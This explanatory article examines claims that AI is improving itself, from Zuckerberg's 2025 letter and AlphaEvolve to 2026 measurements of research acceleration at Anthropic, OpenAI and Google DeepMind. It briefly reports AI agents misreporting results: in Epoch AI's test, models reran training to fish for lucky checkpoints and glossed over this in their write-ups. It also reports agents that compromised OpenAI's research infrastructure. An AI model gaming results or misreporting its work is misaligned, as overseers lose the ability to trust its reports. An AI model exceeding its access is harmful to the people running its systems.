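Zuckerberg gave the example when an analyst asked what he had learned in recent months that explained his changes of strategy. He replied that the most aggressive forecasts about AI had so far been the most accurate. As one sign of this, he told investors that Meta teams had adapted Llama 4, the company's latest language model, to build autonomous agents that helped improve the Facebook algorithm. He called this "fairly profound", but said it was happening "in low volume" and that he was not sure it had contributed much to the quarter's earnings.

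He gave the same example in September 2025 on the podcast ACCESS, this time to explain the sentence in the letter. According to Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, he said that a Facebook team's agent had checked in "a number of changes" of the kind that would get a mid-level engineer promoted. These changes were still a low percentage of all the improvements to Facebook and Instagram. "So, that's what I was talking about when I said glimpses", he said.

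If this account is accurate, the agent did useful engineering work on a live product. Such products are a plausible place for an agent to succeed. Zuckerberg had told investors that hundreds or thousands of people could work productively on these systems because Meta has well-developed ways for each person to test changes without understanding the whole. An agent could use the same tests to check whether a change helped.

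But Facebook's algorithm is not part of Llama 4, so improving it did not make the model running the agent any more capable. A better feed could help Meta build a better language model only indirectly, for example by earning money for more chips. Zuckerberg described the agent as "an AI that is building AI", which is more accurate than the letter. The example supports the letter only if "our AI systems improving themselves" means that one of Meta's systems was improving another.

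He did not say how many changes the agent made, how many of its attempts failed, how much the successful ones helped, or who chose the problems and approved the code. If the agent proposed 500 changes and engineers picked the best five, those five might well look like the work of a good engineer, but the engineers who picked them would deserve much of the credit. On the call he reported that better recommendations had raised the time people spent on Facebook by 5 percent and on Instagram by 6 percent that quarter. The agents' contribution was small by his own account, so they can't have caused much of that increase.

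Zuckerberg had said in April that Meta was building an AI engineer to advance Llama itself. An agent that had already improved Llama would have been a far better example of self-improvement than one that improved Facebook. Meta may have had other cases, because he called Facebook's "one of the early examples" and avoided discussing research in detail on the call. But when an analyst asked about technical obstacles, he described self-improvement as an important area of research and said Meta would need to develop a way for AI to improve itself, which is a goal rather than a result. In the September interview, he said he had started the new laboratory because Meta was not on the path it needed to reach the frontier of AI. Any self-improvement in its language models had evidently not been enough to fix that.

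### What "improving itself" can mean

People use "self-improvement" for anything from an engineer using an AI tool to a machine that needs no engineers. The table lists five meanings, the human work that remains under each, and the evidence that would establish each one. "Serving" means running a finished model for its users.

| Meaning | What people still do | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
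| AI helps people write its software | Choose the work, give instructions, review the code | Records of what AI wrote, and a comparison showing that the system improved sooner or more because of it |
| AI optimises one component of its own training or serving | Choose the component, decide how to score it, approve the result | Speed or cost before and after, on real work that the AI did not see while optimising |
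| A model trains on its own outputs | Design the method and run the training | Higher scores than the same model without this training, on tests that the model does not grade |
| AI carries out research steps | Set the goals, provide computing power, judge the findings | Findings that others can reproduce, with a record of failed attempts and human help |
| AI builds its successor unaided | Nothing, once the process has started | A better model made without human decisions, which then makes a better one in the same way |

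A company doesn't have to do these in order. People can, for example, train a model on its own outputs without any AI carrying out research. Only the last meaning matches full recursive self-improvement.

Researchers had demonstrated weaker forms of self-improvement well before Zuckerberg's letter. In *Your AI Can Improve Itself*, Bouchard points to Self-Rewarding Language Models, a January 2024 method in which a model grades its own answers and trains on the results. The model got better at both grading and answering. But a model trained this way may learn to produce whatever it grades highly, so someone else needs to grade the final test.

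Other researchers have built agents that rewrite their own code. The idea comes from the Gödel machine, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that changes itself only when it can prove mathematically that the change will help. Such proofs cannot be obtained in practice. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* presents an agent that works without them, developed with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had published a similar system, the Gödel Agent, in October 2024. According to Live Science, it outperformed agents designed by people on several kinds of task. These systems do improve themselves, but only by rewriting the program around a language model, without changing the model itself. They come closest to AI optimising one of its own components.

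### AlphaEvolve and Google's own systems

The best-documented claim of 2025 is about AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google's AI laboratory announced in May. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), people supply a program to improve and an automatic way to score each version. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the code. The system runs and scores the new versions, then uses the most promising ones as examples when it prompts the models for further changes.

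One of the agent's tasks was to speed up a kernel, a small program that carries out a basic operation on an AI chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices (tables of numbers), which AI training does constantly, and it first divides them into smaller tiles. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agent searched for a better rule for choosing the tile size, using half of a collection of realistic matrix shapes for the search and the other half to test the result. The new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the experts' rule did, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

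The gap between the two figures follows from the time formula for partial speed-ups. If the kernel took a fraction k of training time and now runs 1.23 times as fast, then:

Training time saved = k × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

This puts k, the kernel's share of training time, at about 5 percent, so training would be only about 5 percent shorter even if the kernel took no time.

AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job, even if its processor is half idle. The new rule fits jobs together better and recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Novikov and colleagues tested it in a simulator on recent work that the agent had not seen, and measurements after Google introduced it confirmed the gain. The rule benefits everything Google runs in those data centres,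 not only AI. Google DeepMind also reports a speed-up of up to 32.5 percent for a kernel used in many language models and a simplified circuit for a future Google AI chip.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and made Gemini's training faster, so it optimised a component of its own underlying model's training. Google named the system, the component, the measure and the size of the improvement, all of which Zuckerberg left out. People still chose the problems, set up the scoring and decided to use the results. The agent also saved engineers' time, though that estimate is less firm because the paper reports a reduction from several months of work to days, while the announcement a month earlier reported one from weeks to days.

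A 1 percent saving doesn't by itself make progress accelerate. If AlphaEvolve found ten such savings one after another, training would take about 10 percent less time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). For progress to accelerate, the time saved would also have to lead to models that found later savings faster or found larger ones. The 2025 results don't show whether this happened.

### Altman's "larval" version and Claude Code

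Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar but much more careful claim in June 2025. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that existing AI tools would help people create better AI systems. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said in the same sentence that it was not the same as an AI "completely autonomously updating its own code". Fortune (2025) correctly explained that he meant researchers using AI to develop more capable AI. IBTimes UK nevertheless reported in the full headline of *'The Takeoff Has Started'* that he had said AI was already rewriting its own code, which the article itself contradicted.

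Altman's claim fits the first row of the table, AI helping people to build AI. His only figure came from scientists who had told OpenAI that they were two or three times as productive as before. The developers in METR's first trial also believed that AI had sped them up, but it had slowed them down. Even if AI researchers had become two or three times as productive, research would be only 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast under Ryan Greenblatt's formula, without more computing power for experiments.

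Anthropic's statements that Claude Code largely wrote itself (about 90 percent of its code, as of January 2026) belong in the same row. Claude Code is the program through which the language model Claude works on code, and the model gets most of its ability from training. When Claude Code adds a feature to itself, the tool may get better while the model stays the same.

A better tool can still make the same model more useful, and Anthropic's engineers can use it to write the software that trains the next model, so improving the tool could also help improve later models. The 90 percent figure doesn't show that Claude Code has improved itself or later models. To show that it had improved itself, Anthropic could run one fixed version of Claude on the same tasks with an old and a new version of the tool. To show that it had improved later models, Anthropic would need evidence that they arrived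 sooner or performed better because of it.

### Whether the wording was fair

Zuckerberg's wording is defensible. "Glimpses" and "slow for now" are modest, and he never claimed that people had no part in the improvement. He also played down the importance of the example he gave. Google had already shown that AI could make part of its own training faster, so his claim was plausible. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* similarly argued that self-improving computers already existed in narrow domains but that runaway ones did not.

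Zuckerberg wrote that AI systems were improving "themselves" and then immediately that superintelligence was in sight, so readers will naturally assume that the first is leading to the second. An agent that occasionally improves Facebook's ranking is little reason to believe that. "Undeniable" was also a strange word for a claim that he had given readers no way to examine. Altman ruled out the strongest reading of his claim in the same sentence, and Zuckerberg could easily have done so too.

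### What Meta published afterwards

Meta does not appear to have published how many changes the Facebook agent made or what effects they had. The closest thing to later support is *KernelEvolve* (2025), in which Meta's engineers describe an agent that writes and optimises kernels for the company's recommendation models, mainly those that rank ads. Writing a kernel for one type of chip can take an expert two to eight weeks, and Meta uses chips from Nvidia and AMD as well as its own. The agent writes a kernel, tests its correctness, measures its speed and searches for a better version. It also uses stored information about each chip, including Meta's own chips, which language models would not have learned about in training.

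The engineers report that the agent cut development time from weeks to hours. It produced correct versions of 160 standard operations on three types of hardware, 480 combinations in all, and some kernels for Meta's products ran up to 17 times as fast as the versions in PyTorch, a standard AI software library. The 17 is a maximum, and a general-purpose library is an easier comparison than code that an expert has tuned for one chip. (Google measured its 23 percent against a rule designed by experts.)

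*KernelEvolve* is good evidence that AI was doing valuable optimisation work at Meta, and it has the kind of detail that the letter lacked. But it appeared months after the letter, and it too describes one kind of AI improving another, with a language model writing code that makes the ad-ranking models run faster. It doesn't show that Llama had improved itself by July 2025.

Zuckerberg returned to the subject in August 2026 with a much longer essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, reports that Zuckerberg assumes every competitive laboratory will have to devote substantial computing power to self-improvement once models are capable of it, or fall behind. Zuckerberg wants Meta and others to build so much capacity that they can keep up and still use most of it for people's own goals. A year after calling the first signs of self-improvement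 undeniable, he was, on Heath's account, treating it as something to prepare for.

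## Whether AI development has sped up since

The executives who spoke of early self-improvement in 2025 published few measurements to support the claim. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published many more in 2026. Most of these measure how well AI does research tasks. A few measure how fast new models are improving, which is more direct evidence of whether AI has sped up development, although models can also improve faster for other reasons.

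Anthropic gave its first answer in April 2026, in the system card (the document of test results that accompanies a new model) for Mythos Preview. In the passage Kwa quotes, Anthropic put its acceleration "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace and described the gains as concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". It did not publish the method behind this estimate. In a May review of Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was the report's reliance on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

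### How well Claude does research

In June Anthropic published the results of a test that it repeats with every new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

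The comparison between models is fair because they all had the same task, but the figure of 52 is much less informative. Anthropic warns that it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and cautions against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Google's AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent when it worked on code that experts had already tuned.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. It found 129 moments in its researchers' own sessions, from January to March 2026, when the researcher took an unhelpful direction. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose the model's idea 51 percent of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November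 2025, and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic had picked moments when those researchers chose badly, which made them easy to beat. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. At these rates, Claude would match the researchers overall only if about two-thirds of their decisions were poor (0.68 × 64 + 0.32 × 20 ≈ 50). The results are therefore better evidence that the models improved, from 51 to 64 percent, than that their judgement is good.

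Claude's best result came from a complete research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. On Anthropic's scale, 0 percent is what the weak supervisor achieves alone, and 100 percent is what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

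Anthropic did not present any of this as recursive self-improvement. It wrote, "We are not there yet", and added that such a process was not inevitable. It thought the largest remaining gap was in deciding which goals are worth pursuing.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a second report under the same title, which estimated how often agents complete, without human help, the tasks its researchers give them. For tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35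 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

The averages cover very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A laboratory could therefore hand most of its monitoring to agents and still need engineers to write much of its code.

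These rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. If researchers learned between March and October which jobs agents do well, the success rate would have risen even if the agents had not improved. The rate understates the improvement if researchers also began delegating harder jobs. OpenAI's records suggest that this happened to some extent, since agents were doing a wider range of work by August than in January, though still very little high-level planning.

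Other figures in the two reports measure how much AI was used, whether or not it produced anything useful. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in August, and $2,400 by the November report. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put the heaviest users' bills at up to $23,000 a day.

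The number of experiments per researcher comes closer to measuring results, and in August it was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, and researchers with more chips can run more experiments with or without AI's help. OpenAI expected its overall pace to rise less than these counts.

The agents also caused delays at OpenAI that a count of completed tasks leaves out. In July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks.

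### A test of invention

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI could do a whole research project alone (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on AI chips and asked them to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch judged the results against a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method or had access to the internet.

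Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain when results were compared after similar amounts of time. A more generous count, which doesn't adjust for how much Sol's method slowed training, gives 35 percent. Even this small gain seems to have come from techniques that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A laboratory using such agents would have to check all of their findings, which would use up some of the time they save.

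Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, but did not match the original's results. Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it after several bad results. Both models had difficulty carrying out the idea even though they probably knew it.

This result seems to conflict with the 97 percent that Claude agents reached in Anthropic's project. The difference is partly due to the standard of comparison. Anthropic compared its agents with two people's work over one week, while Epoch AI compared its agents with a finished method that had worked well enough to publish. Epoch AI also used only one human method, so its result could understate or overstate the agents' ability. Because its agents worked alone, the test does not measure how much they would speed up a researcher who steers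 them and discards their bad ideas.

### The pace at Anthropic

The most thorough outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

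The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, a pace of 1.9 means it now rises by 19. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives results from several analyses of the data.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
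|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do, in which case including the competitors would hide some of Anthropic's real progress. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result may not carry over to messier work, because much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

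Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Salvaggio describes METR's assessment as commissioned, but METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models.

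Anthropic's public statements had tended to make it look slower, although it had a financial reason to look fast. In August it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

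The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of pace plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the removed evidence.

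### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Progress had sped up by a similar amount before coding agents existed. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. People made those advances, so a faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI is responsible. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the doubling it found at Anthropic is in addition to most of that earlier speedup.

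METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic, but says this is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other causes probably contributed to its early part, in late 2025.

The computing power used for experiments may explain more of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test their additional ideas. Counting those chips separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Under Ryan Greenblatt's formula, for example, researchers must be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research if their computing power stays the same, but only twice as productive if it also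 doubles.

Tadepalli argues from Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than a record of how many chips the company used. The disagreement is also partly about what it means for AI to cause the acceleration. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was a cause of the whole acceleration, even though a limit on chips would still have slowed it.

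Cotra instead starts from the doubled pace and infers how much AI must be helping each researcher. Researchers' work is only one input to progress, so Cotra estimates that AI would have had to speed up that work 4 to 9 times to double the overall pace, and perhaps 10 times to keep it doubled as good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

That is far above Kwa's central estimate of 2.5, but much of the gap comes from the assumptions. If AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, a pace of 1.9 means that AI alone raised overall progress to 1.72 times its old rate. If better methods account for two-thirds of progress, as Greenblatt estimates, research must be moving 2.08 times as fast (2/3 × 2.08 + 1/3 ≈ 1.72). Under his formula, with no extra computing power for experiments, researchers must be about 3.8 times as productive to reach that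 speed (2.08^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.8). At a pace of 1.4, the same calculation gives about 2.0 times. Kwa's figure, which he derived from the second quarter, lies between these two results. The staff's figure of 12 deserves less weight because people have often misjudged how AI affects their own speed.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a simple extrapolation, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. The extrapolation assumes that each speedup leads to the next at least as quickly. METR measured one speedup, and if Cotra is right that ideas are becoming harder to find, AI has to help more each year just to maintain the new pace.

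### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI was writing most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the laboratory's internal index of capabilities rose at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

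At the end of November, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The newspaper explains the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors. That is a much weaker claim than AI building its successors unaided, and it is compatible with people working on 88 percent of code changes.

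The looser definition does not remove the conflict, because in October the laboratory had credited its above-trend result to other causes. Both accounts could still be true if progress would have slowed without AI. Suppose Google's index used to rise by 10 points a year but would now rise by only 7 without AI, because the easier improvements have already been made. If AI adds 3 points, it is a major factor in the year's progress, but the index rises only as fast as before.

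Kavukcuoglu also spoke at least four weeks after the October report, when newer models were available. But the faster releases the newspaper mentions are weak evidence of faster progress, since a company can divide the same yearly improvement among two models or four. For the period up to October, the measured index is better evidence than a remark in an interview.

### The same share of code at a different pace

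AI writes most of the code at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. METR estimates that one has nearly doubled its pace, but the other reported no significant change. The two results use different indexes, and the gap would be smaller if METR's estimate of 1.4 is correct. Even so, the share of code AI writes evidently does not determine how fast a laboratory's models improve.

Two laboratories where AI writes the same share of the code can speed up by different amounts. Suppose a hypothetical project takes ten days without AI: two for writing code and eight for waiting for experiments, fixing failed runs and interpreting results. At the first laboratory, AI writes 90 percent of the code and cuts the two days of coding to half a day. The project then takes 8.5 days, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. At the second, AI also writes 90 percent of the code, with the same saving, and it monitors experiments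 overnight, restarts failed runs and does much of the analysis. This cuts the other eight days to four, so the project takes 4.5 days, a speed-up of about 2.2 times.

OpenAI's records suggest that this second kind of help is growing. In January its researchers used agents mainly for research and infrastructure code. By August they were also using them much more for technical help and for monitoring runs, work that need not add any code to the codebase. Fewer researchers were asking colleagues for help in one of the main support channels, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions.

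The share of code written by AI also becomes less informative as it nears 100 percent. Once AI writes 90 percent of a laboratory's code, the share can rise by only 10 more points, even if AI takes over much more of the research.
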